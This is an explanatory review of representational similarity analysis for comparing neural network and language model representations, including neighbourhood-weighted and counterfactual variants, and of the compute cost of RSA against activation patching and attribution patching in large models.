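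Both effects distort comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues report that networks trained on both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy one, and very different from networks trained on only the hard one. Some networks trained on several hard features looked more like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs than like one another. Cosine and Euclidean distances gave similar results in the 2024 study, so changing the measure is unlikely to solve the problem.

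In small transformers, simpler features usually accounted for more of the variance in the representations, as did features that the models had to output earlier. But in some image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, even though shape was the slowest feature to learn and colour the fastest. An analyst therefore can't correct an RSA score by assuming that it understates the more complex property. These results come from small networks trained on artificial tasks, so expecting imbalances of the same size in large language models is an extrapolation.

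### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how weak the link between representation and computation can be. Ordinary encryption hides information from anyone without the key. Homomorphic encryption also allows calculations on the information while it is still encrypted. Each step produces an encrypted result that decrypts to what the same step would have given on the original data.

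A toy version uses a secret odd number, say 101. It encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a small even number and a multiple of 101, so a 1 could become 1 + 6 + 7 × 101 = 714 or 1 + 2 + 4 × 101 = 407. It decrypts a number by dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd. The remainders here are 7 and 3, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

Someone without the key can still calculate with the encrypted bits. The sum of 714 and 407 is 1,121, which leaves an even remainder of 10 and so decrypts to 0, the correct answer for 1 + 1 mod 2. Their product is 290,598, which leaves an odd remainder of 21 and so decrypts to 1, the correct answer for 1 × 1. As long as the remainders stay small, addition and multiplication are enough to compute the hard feature from the previous experiment, or any other logical function.

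Homomorphic encryption uses new random numbers each time, so two encryptions of 1 need not be any closer together than an encryption of 1 and an encryption of 0. RSA would find almost no alignment with the hidden values, and a linear probe would also fail, even though the system computes with those values exactly. Lampinen and colleagues offer this as an extreme case. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that such inefficiency may partly explain why brains and trained networks use simpler formats. RSA depends on their tendency to do so, because it can find a property only if inputs that share it have similar activations.

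### Agreement on near and distant sentences

In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) examined the reasons for high RSA scores between language models. They compared 16 models: eight of the BERT type, two versions of GPT-2, and six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 7 billion parameters. They averaged each sentence's token vectors in the second-to-last layer and measured dissimilarity as one minus the Pearson correlation.

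In a large sample, most pairs of sentences have little to do with each other. Two models could get a high RSA score by agreeing that sentences about football differ from sentences about banking, while disagreeing about which football sentences are most alike. Wu and Khosla therefore introduced *neighbourhood-weighted RSA* (NW-RSA), which can give more weight to pairs that are close together:

NW-RSA = Σ w u′ v′ / √(Σ w u′² · Σ w v′²)

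The sums run over all pairs of sentences. For each pair, u′ is the rank of its dissimilarity among all pairs in model A minus the weighted average rank, and v′ is the same for model B. If w = 1 for every pair, the formula gives the ordinary Spearman correlation.

They tried two kinds of weight. The all-or-nothing version gives a pair a weight of 1 if either sentence is among the other's k nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. The graded version lets the weight fall off smoothly with the dissimilarities D in the two models:

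w = exp[−(D_A + D_B) / 2τ]

A small τ concentrates the weight on close pairs, and a very large τ brings back ordinary RSA.

Wu and Khosla applied this to two collections of 10,000 sentences from the web. With neighbourhoods of 50 sentences, the all-or-nothing version gave a score of about 0.10. The score rose to 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 2,000 and approached the ordinary RSA score of about 0.53 as the neighbourhoods grew. Graded weights produced the same pattern.

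The formula doesn't force scores to rise in this way. In a simulation with five classes of points, Wu and Khosla kept the arrangement within each class but moved the classes relative to one another. NW-RSA was 1.00 for the smallest neighbourhoods, while ordinary RSA was 0.14.

But the 0.10 probably understates local agreement. Keeping every pair that is close in either model brings in pairs that are close in one and far apart in the other, which lowers the correlation. If two models have unrelated ranks and we keep only the few pairs that rank lowest in one or the other, about half of these pairs have a very low rank in model A and any rank at all in model B, and the other half the reverse. Their correlation is about −0.6, whereas the ordinary RSA score would be 0. A score of 0.10 can therefore reflect considerable agreement, and some of the rise to 0.53 comes from how the pairs were selected.

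The graded version avoids this bias because its weight is a product of one factor for each model, so unrelated dissimilarities still have a correlation of zero after weighting. It is therefore better evidence that local agreement is weaker. The size of the gap is less certain, partly because close pairs differ little in distance, so small discrepancies can easily change their order.

These results are compatible with those of Gröger and colleagues, who found after calibration that better models agree more about nearest neighbours but show no such trend in global similarity. Gröger and colleagues looked at how agreement between vision and language models changes with ability, while Wu and Khosla compared near and distant pairs within the same two models. Local agreement could double from 0.05 to 0.10 as models improve and still be far below a global score that stays at 0.53.

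They also measured local agreement differently. Gröger and colleagues used a measure of neighbour overlap that ignores the order of the neighbours, whereas NW-RSA depends on the order of the distances. Two models could share eight of ten neighbours and still rank those eight differently by distance.

Sentences can also be alike linguistically without being close together in a model. Wu and Khosla used a language model to write 150 groups of 50 sentences for each of five kinds of likeness. The average RSA score across the 150 starting sentences of each kind was 0.48. Within groups, it was 0.50 for sentences with the same meaning, 0.52 for those that set the same task, 0.46 for a shared context and 0.44 for the same statement about different people or things. Only sentences with the same grammatical form scored much lower, at 0.33. The models' agreement therefore does not come only from distinguishing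 broad topics.

### Changing the sentences for one model

To find out which properties the agreement depends on, Wu and Khosla introduced *counterfactual RSA* (CF-RSA). They leave model A's sentences intact and compute its dissimilarities D_A(i, j) as usual. For model B, they compare each intact sentence xᵢ with an altered version g(xⱼ) of each other sentence:

D_B,g(i, j) = d(f_B(xᵢ), f_B(g(xⱼ)))

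Here f_B gives model B's vector for a sentence and d is the dissimilarity between two vectors. CF-RSA is the Spearman correlation between D_A and D_B,g over all ordered pairs of different sentences. If g changes nothing, CF-RSA equals the ordinary RSA score. A large drop from that score shows that the alteration matters to the comparison.

In one set of 750 sentence pairs, the alteration added or removed a negation, so that "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" became "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". The correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.18. Wu and Khosla call this a change of logical scope. Other alterations had almost no effect, even when they changed the meaning completely:

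- swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president"
- changing the grammatical structure of an embedded clause
- reversing the order of two sentences.

Wu and Khosla infer that agreement on these inputs depends largely on shared words. The models may still represent who advised whom. Differences in vocabulary may account for most of the distance between sentences in a set, and swapping two nouns could move a sentence's vector only slightly by comparison. A model could then encode the roles clearly, but in a direction with little variance.

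The score for negation would drop even if model A ignored negation and only model B responded strongly to it, because only B receives the altered sentences. To test whether the models treat negation alike, a researcher could compute the intact-against-altered matrix for each model and correlate the two matrices. If the models respond in the same way, much of the lost agreement should return.

Negating a sentence also changes some of its words. The drop was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network, which suggests that the word changes aren't its only cause. Wu and Khosla acknowledge that an alteration may change several properties at once, so the results show sensitivity to the alteration but don't identify which property is responsible.

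In another experiment, one model received intact sentences and the other received rewritten or rearranged ones.

| Sentences given to the other model | RSA |
|---|---|
| Intact | 0.47 |
| Paraphrased | 0.44 |
| Words in random order | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing changes many of the words in a sentence but keeps its meaning, while scrambling only changes the word order. If the models agreed only because of vocabulary, scrambling should have reduced their agreement less than paraphrasing did. That was true in the first layer, but scrambling reduced agreement more in deeper layers, so those layers must respond to more than which words are present. This is some of the best evidence in the study that the shared similarities have to do with meaning or sentence structure, although random word order is also unusual input that may disturb a model in other ways.

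The last experiment limits that conclusion. Both models received the same inputs, some of which had no meaning. RSA was about 0.48 for sentences with only one invented word, 0.38 for lists of real words, and 0.34 for sentences whose content words had all been replaced with invented ones. It was 0.31 for shuffled lists of invented words, which have neither meaning nor grammar. These lists still differ from one another in length and spelling, and the models may agree about little more than that. A moderate RSA score between two language models is therefore compatible with no shared meaning.

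The error bars in these experiments probably understate the uncertainty, because each model appears in 15 of the 120 pairs. The study also covers only English sentences and fairly small models.

### What controlled inputs can establish

Defenders of RSA can accept most of these criticisms but reply that they apply to its use on uncontrolled inputs. Dujmović and colleagues themselves write that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". In a follow-up, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues encourage researchers to do more RSA studies that manipulate images in ways motivated by theory.

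Evidence also suggests that similar geometry tends to go with similar behaviour. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models using a range of similarity measures and tests of behaviour. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance, which rotates one network's activations to fit the other's, agreed best with how similarly the models behaved. This supports using geometry to compare whole networks, but it doesn't show which feature produced a match. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a 2026 critique of similarity analysis, concludes that standard measures can't distinguish networks with the same circuits from networks that merely produce the same overall output.

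RSA is more informative with controlled inputs because rival explanations then predict different similarities. For example, the inputs could be an open-ended antonym prompt, a multiple-choice antonym prompt and a multiple-choice plural prompt. If a component encodes the relation (antonym or plural), its activations should be most similar for the two antonym prompts, but if it encodes the question format, they should be most similar for the two multiple-choice prompts. Both predictions can't be true, so the result counts against at least one explanation.

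If the similarities follow the relation across formats, wordings and vocabularies, the researcher can conclude that the component distinguishes prompts by relation, or by something that varies with relation in all of those conditions. Testing more conditions rules out more alternatives. The conclusion applies only to prompts like those tested, because a different set might bring out another feature, as happened with the pixel in the image networks.

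A failed prediction is less informative, because it shows only that the relation does not dominate the similarities. The component may still encode the relation weakly, and the model may rely on that weak signal. A probe tested on a format it was not trained on would help to distinguish a weak representation from a missing one, and an intervention could then test whether the model uses the representation.

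## Whether the method scales better than causal intervention

An intervention can test whether a model relies on a signal that RSA has found or missed, but it usually takes more computation than RSA. Yousefi and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer RSA, writing that, unlike causal interventions, it "scales efficiently to very large language models". However, the only interventions they called unviable at that size were automated circuit searches, which test huge numbers of components and connections. Patching a few thousand attention heads takes much less computation.

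### The cost of scoring every head

Suppose a researcher wants to score every attention head in a 70-billion-parameter model on the 1,050 word-relation prompts of Opiełka and colleagues. The model has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in total. One forward pass (a run of the model on one prompt) produces the activations of all the heads, so RSA needs 1,050 passes. Exhaustive patching needs a separate pass for every combination of head and prompt, or 5,376,000 passes.

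The operation counts below are rough estimates, calculated by assuming 50 tokens per prompt and two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. A pass then takes 50 × 2 × 70 billion = 7 × 10¹² operations, and the 1,050 passes for RSA take about 7 × 10¹⁵.

RSA also has to compare the prompts, which form 550,725 pairs. If each head's output is a vector of 8,192 numbers, a dot product takes about 16,000 operations. Comparing every pair for all 5,120 heads takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, less than 1 per cent of the number needed for the passes.

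Exhaustive patching takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 5,000 times as many as RSA. But much of that work is unnecessary if the researcher patches only the last token, as in the study of word relations. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so patching the last token doesn't change the activations of the other 49. The researcher can save the results for those tokens and recompute only the last one, starting from the patched layer. This reduces the number of operations about a hundredfold.

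The table also includes attribution patching, which approximates every head's effect using two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. In the table, a backward pass counts as one forward pass, and the assumed chip sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for data-centre hardware.

| Method | Equivalent full passes | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1,050 | 7 × 10¹⁵ | 37 seconds |
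| Attribution patching | 3,150 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 minutes |
| Patching, earlier tokens saved | 56,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 33 minutes |
| Patching, full pass each time | 5,376,000 | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 52 hours |

Real runs would be slower. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the model usually needs several chips, and processing one token at a time uses them inefficiently unless the researcher batches many prompts. At this size, RSA takes minutes and patching takes hours or days, but patching is still feasible. Opiełka and colleagues patched every head in models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. To save computation, they gave the multiple-choice prompts three examples instead of five. They acknowledge supercomputer time but don't say how much of it they used for patching.

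Patching becomes impractical when the components are much smaller. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. Patching each of them with a full pass would take about 4 × 10²³ operations, roughly two-thirds of the computation used to train the model. Training on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token.

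RSA doesn't offer a low-compute alternative to patching for single neurons, because a single neuron produces one number per token, and the cosine between two single numbers is always 1 or −1. RSA suits heads and layers, where exhaustive patching takes a lot of compute but is feasible.

Probing saves as many passes as RSA does, because it uses the same recorded activations. It needs the same 1,050 passes, plus a little extra computation to fit the classifier.

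### When the number of prompts matters

Doubling the number of prompts doubles the number of passes but roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare. Under the same assumptions, the comparisons would take as much compute as the passes at about 170,000 prompts. If the researcher records each head's output before the layer mixes them, each vector has only 128 numbers, and the two would take equal compute at about 11 million prompts.

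Memory becomes a problem sooner. At four bytes per similarity, one head's matrix takes about 2 megabytes for 1,050 prompts, counting each pair once. The matrix takes 200 megabytes for 10,000 sentences, the number in each of Wu and Khosla's web collections, and 20 gigabytes for 100,000. Computing a Spearman correlation also requires ranking all those values.

Researchers can avoid much of this computation by sampling pairs. Schiekiera and colleagues used 500,000 of the 12.5 million possible pairs of their 5,000 nouns, or 4 per cent. Researchers can also reorganise the calculation. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), which compares brain regions with the layers of neural networks, reports that a matrix reformulation makes large-scale RSA efficient.

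For cosine similarities and a Pearson correlation with a matrix of ones and zeros, one shortcut avoids the pairs entirely. If the researcher rescales every prompt vector to length 1, the similarities within a group of n prompts add up to

(‖sum of the n vectors‖² − n) / 2

In the earlier example with four prompts, the sum of the rescaled vectors for prompts 1 and 2 has a squared length of 3.6. The formula gives their cosine as (3.6 − 2)/2 = 0.8. Applied to all the prompts, the same formula gives the average similarity. The spread of the similarities can be computed from a table of products between units, which has 128 rows and 128 columns for a head. The computation for both grows in proportion to the number of prompts. Spearman correlation has no such shortcut because its ranks depend on the similarity of every pair.

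Significance tests add little computation. Shuffling the prompts 1,000 times reuses the similarities already computed, so for 1,050 prompts and all 5,120 heads it takes about 6 × 10¹² operations, fewer than a single pass through the model.

### Estimating every effect from gradients

Attribution patching replaces millions of separate tests with one calculation per pair of prompts. Neel Nanda described it in 2022 as a fast approximation to patching. The researcher runs the model on a clean prompt and on a reference prompt with a different answer. A backward pass on the clean prompt then gives the gradient g for every component, which measures how quickly the model's loss would change if each number in the component's activation changed slightly. The loss here is the negative log probability of the correct next token. The estimated effect of replacing the clean activation with the reference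 one is

effect ≈ (a_reference − a_clean) · g

Suppose that a head outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (1, 3) on the reference prompt, and that the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's clean output is (−0.3, 0.1). The estimated rise in loss is (−1)(−0.3) + (2)(0.1) = 0.5, so replacing the clean output with the reference output would multiply the correct token's probability by about 0.61.

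One such calculation covers every component at every token position. It takes about three times as much compute as RSA, and this ratio stays the same as models grow. Exhaustive patching also takes more compute than RSA, by a ratio that rises with the number of components.

The estimate assumes the loss changes in a straight line between the two activations, and Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption makes an important component look unimportant. One occurs in attention, where a head computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1. When only one score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. If the score is 8 on the clean prompt and −2 on the reference prompt, the weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12. But the slope at 8 is almost zero, so the straight-line estimate of the drop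 is about 0.003, more than 250 times too small.

The other problem arises when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its effect through later layers. For example, a component may raise the loss by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.95 indirectly, for a total effect of 0.05. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 5 per cent, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

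Their improved version, AtP*, corrects for both problems. It recalculates the attention weights exactly after each replacement and uses the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than two forward passes. To reduce cancellation, AtP* repeats the gradient calculation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 80 more backward passes per prompt pair, or about 40 if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

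For the 1,050 prompts, full AtP* would therefore take roughly as much compute as exact patching at the last token with the earlier tokens saved. It is more efficient when the researcher also wants effects for neurons or for every token position. Kramár and colleagues recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair, so the extra backward passes are less useful when averaging over many pairs.

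False alarms are easy to correct by patching the components with the largest estimates and measuring their effects directly, but missed components are harder to find. Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and calculate from the results, at a chosen confidence level, an upper limit on the size of any effect they missed.

In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any other fast method tried. Its accuracy at 70 billion parameters is therefore an extrapolation, and the researchers say they can't rule out different behaviour in the largest models. They expect it to be less accurate for whole layers, where a replacement makes a bigger change, but patching whole layers exactly takes far fewer passes than patching heads exactly.

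### Interventions in models of 70 billion parameters

In July 2023, before Yousefi and colleagues made their claim, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues published *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, which examined how Chinchilla picks the letter of the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. They needed a large model because the smaller ones couldn't do the task. On a benchmark with four options per question, Chinchilla models with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 25 and 26 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter model.

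The researchers patched only some of the components. Apart from a final rescaling, a model's score for each possible next token is the sum of contributions from all its heads and feed-forward layers, so one pass per prompt gives every direct contribution. When these were averaged over 128 prompts, 45 of the 5,200 components at the last token supplied 80 per cent of the positive contributions to the correct letter's score. The researchers then patched each of the 45 separately, which takes less than 1 per cent of the passes needed for all 5,200. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance.

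Direct contributions were only a rough guide to a component's total effect. One head in layer 24 had a total effect far larger than its direct contribution, because it passed information about the correct option to later heads. A similar head with no direct contribution would not have made the shortlist.

Explaining the heads was harder than finding them. Some heads use signals to locate the correct letter, and the researchers compressed these signals into three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions represented an option's place in the list. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the compressed signals restored only a third to a half of the performance, measured by loss. They describe manual circuit analysis as very labour-intensive, and one of them had to extensively redesign a codebase written for small models.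 At this scale, the skilled work required may limit interventions more than computation does.

Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study that Opiełka and colleagues cite. They built attribution graphs, which estimate how features inside the model influence one another and the answer to a particular prompt, and tested some of the links by suppressing or activating features. Anthropic has not published the model's size, so the study doesn't show how much more computation the method needs as the number of parameters grows.

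RSA has no clear lead over causal intervention in model size, since Opiełka and colleagues used both RSA and patching on a model with 72 billion parameters. *Cognitive Alignment Deciphered* (2026) presents similarity matrices for DeepSeek V3 and R1, which have hundreds of billions of parameters. It also presents matrices for young and old people, so all the matrices apparently come from answers to questions rather than activations. Comparing answers works for a model of any size, but it doesn't measure the model's internal representations.

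### Access and storage

RSA only requires reading activations, while patching requires overwriting them partway through a run, and attribution patching requires gradients, which many programs for running language models don't calculate. Anyone who can download a model's weights can use all three methods with suitable software. Outsiders can't use any of them on the activations of a closed commercial model, because they normally receive only text and sometimes token probabilities.

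If a developer shared recorded activations but not the weights, outsiders could run RSA or train probes, but they couldn't intervene on the model. If the developer shared only the similarity matrices, outsiders could still test new hypotheses against them.

RSA generally needs more storage than patching because it compares prompts with one another. At two bytes per number, the last-token outputs of all 5,120 heads for 1,050 prompts take up 1.4 gigabytes if recorded before the layer mixes them. If recorded afterwards, each head's contribution is 8,192 numbers long and the total is 88 gigabytes. The researcher can reduce this by analysing one layer at a time, or by storing the smaller vectors and using the model's weights to recalculate the larger ones from them.

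Patching with average activations requires storing only one vector per head for each type of prompt. For seven relations in three formats, these vectors take about 28 megabytes. The results add about 22 megabytes, at one four-byte number for each head and prompt. Attribution patching stores little permanently, but its backward pass requires keeping intermediate activations in memory, and longer prompts need more of it.

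### Screening all the heads and testing a few

A method that takes little compute can screen every component, and researchers can then test a shortlist with interventions. With 1,050 prompts, patching 50 heads takes 52,500 full passes, compared with 5.4 million for patching every head.

An RSA shortlist makes sense for testing whether the model uses the heads that represent a relation. It is a poor way to find the heads that affect the answer most, since in Llama 3.1 70B the top 100 heads by RSA and the top 100 by effect on the answer have only six heads in common. Attribution patching is a better screen for those heads because it estimates their effect directly and takes only a few times as much compute as RSA.

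Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, used similarities to decide which layers to intervene on. They compared six base models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with versions further trained in reasoning. Within each model, they used CKA to measure how similar the activations at different points were on 87 mathematics problems. They then gave each point a coordinate, so that points with similar relations to the rest of the model had similar coordinates, and looked for neighbouring layers whose coordinates differed most between the two versions. The spans they chose covered 15 to 35 per cent of the layers.

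To test a span, they copied its weights from the reasoning model into a matching model trained to follow instructions, without further training. Accuracy rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points on the 87 problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. In all 18 combinations of model and problem set, the chosen spans did better than the average of equally wide spans elsewhere, although the confidence interval included zero in 10 of them. In all 18, they also did better than spans chosen by how much the weights had changed, so the similarities provided information that the size of the weight changes did not.

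The screen worked less well with other inputs. When Lee and colleagues used the competition problems both to choose and to test spans, the chosen span beat the average of three random spans in only three of six models on the 2024 problems and one of six on the 2025 problems. They could detect this because they also tested spans that the screen had not selected. Researchers who start from an RSA shortlist can run a similar check by patching random groups of the rejected heads. A large effect in any group would show that the shortlist had missed important heads.
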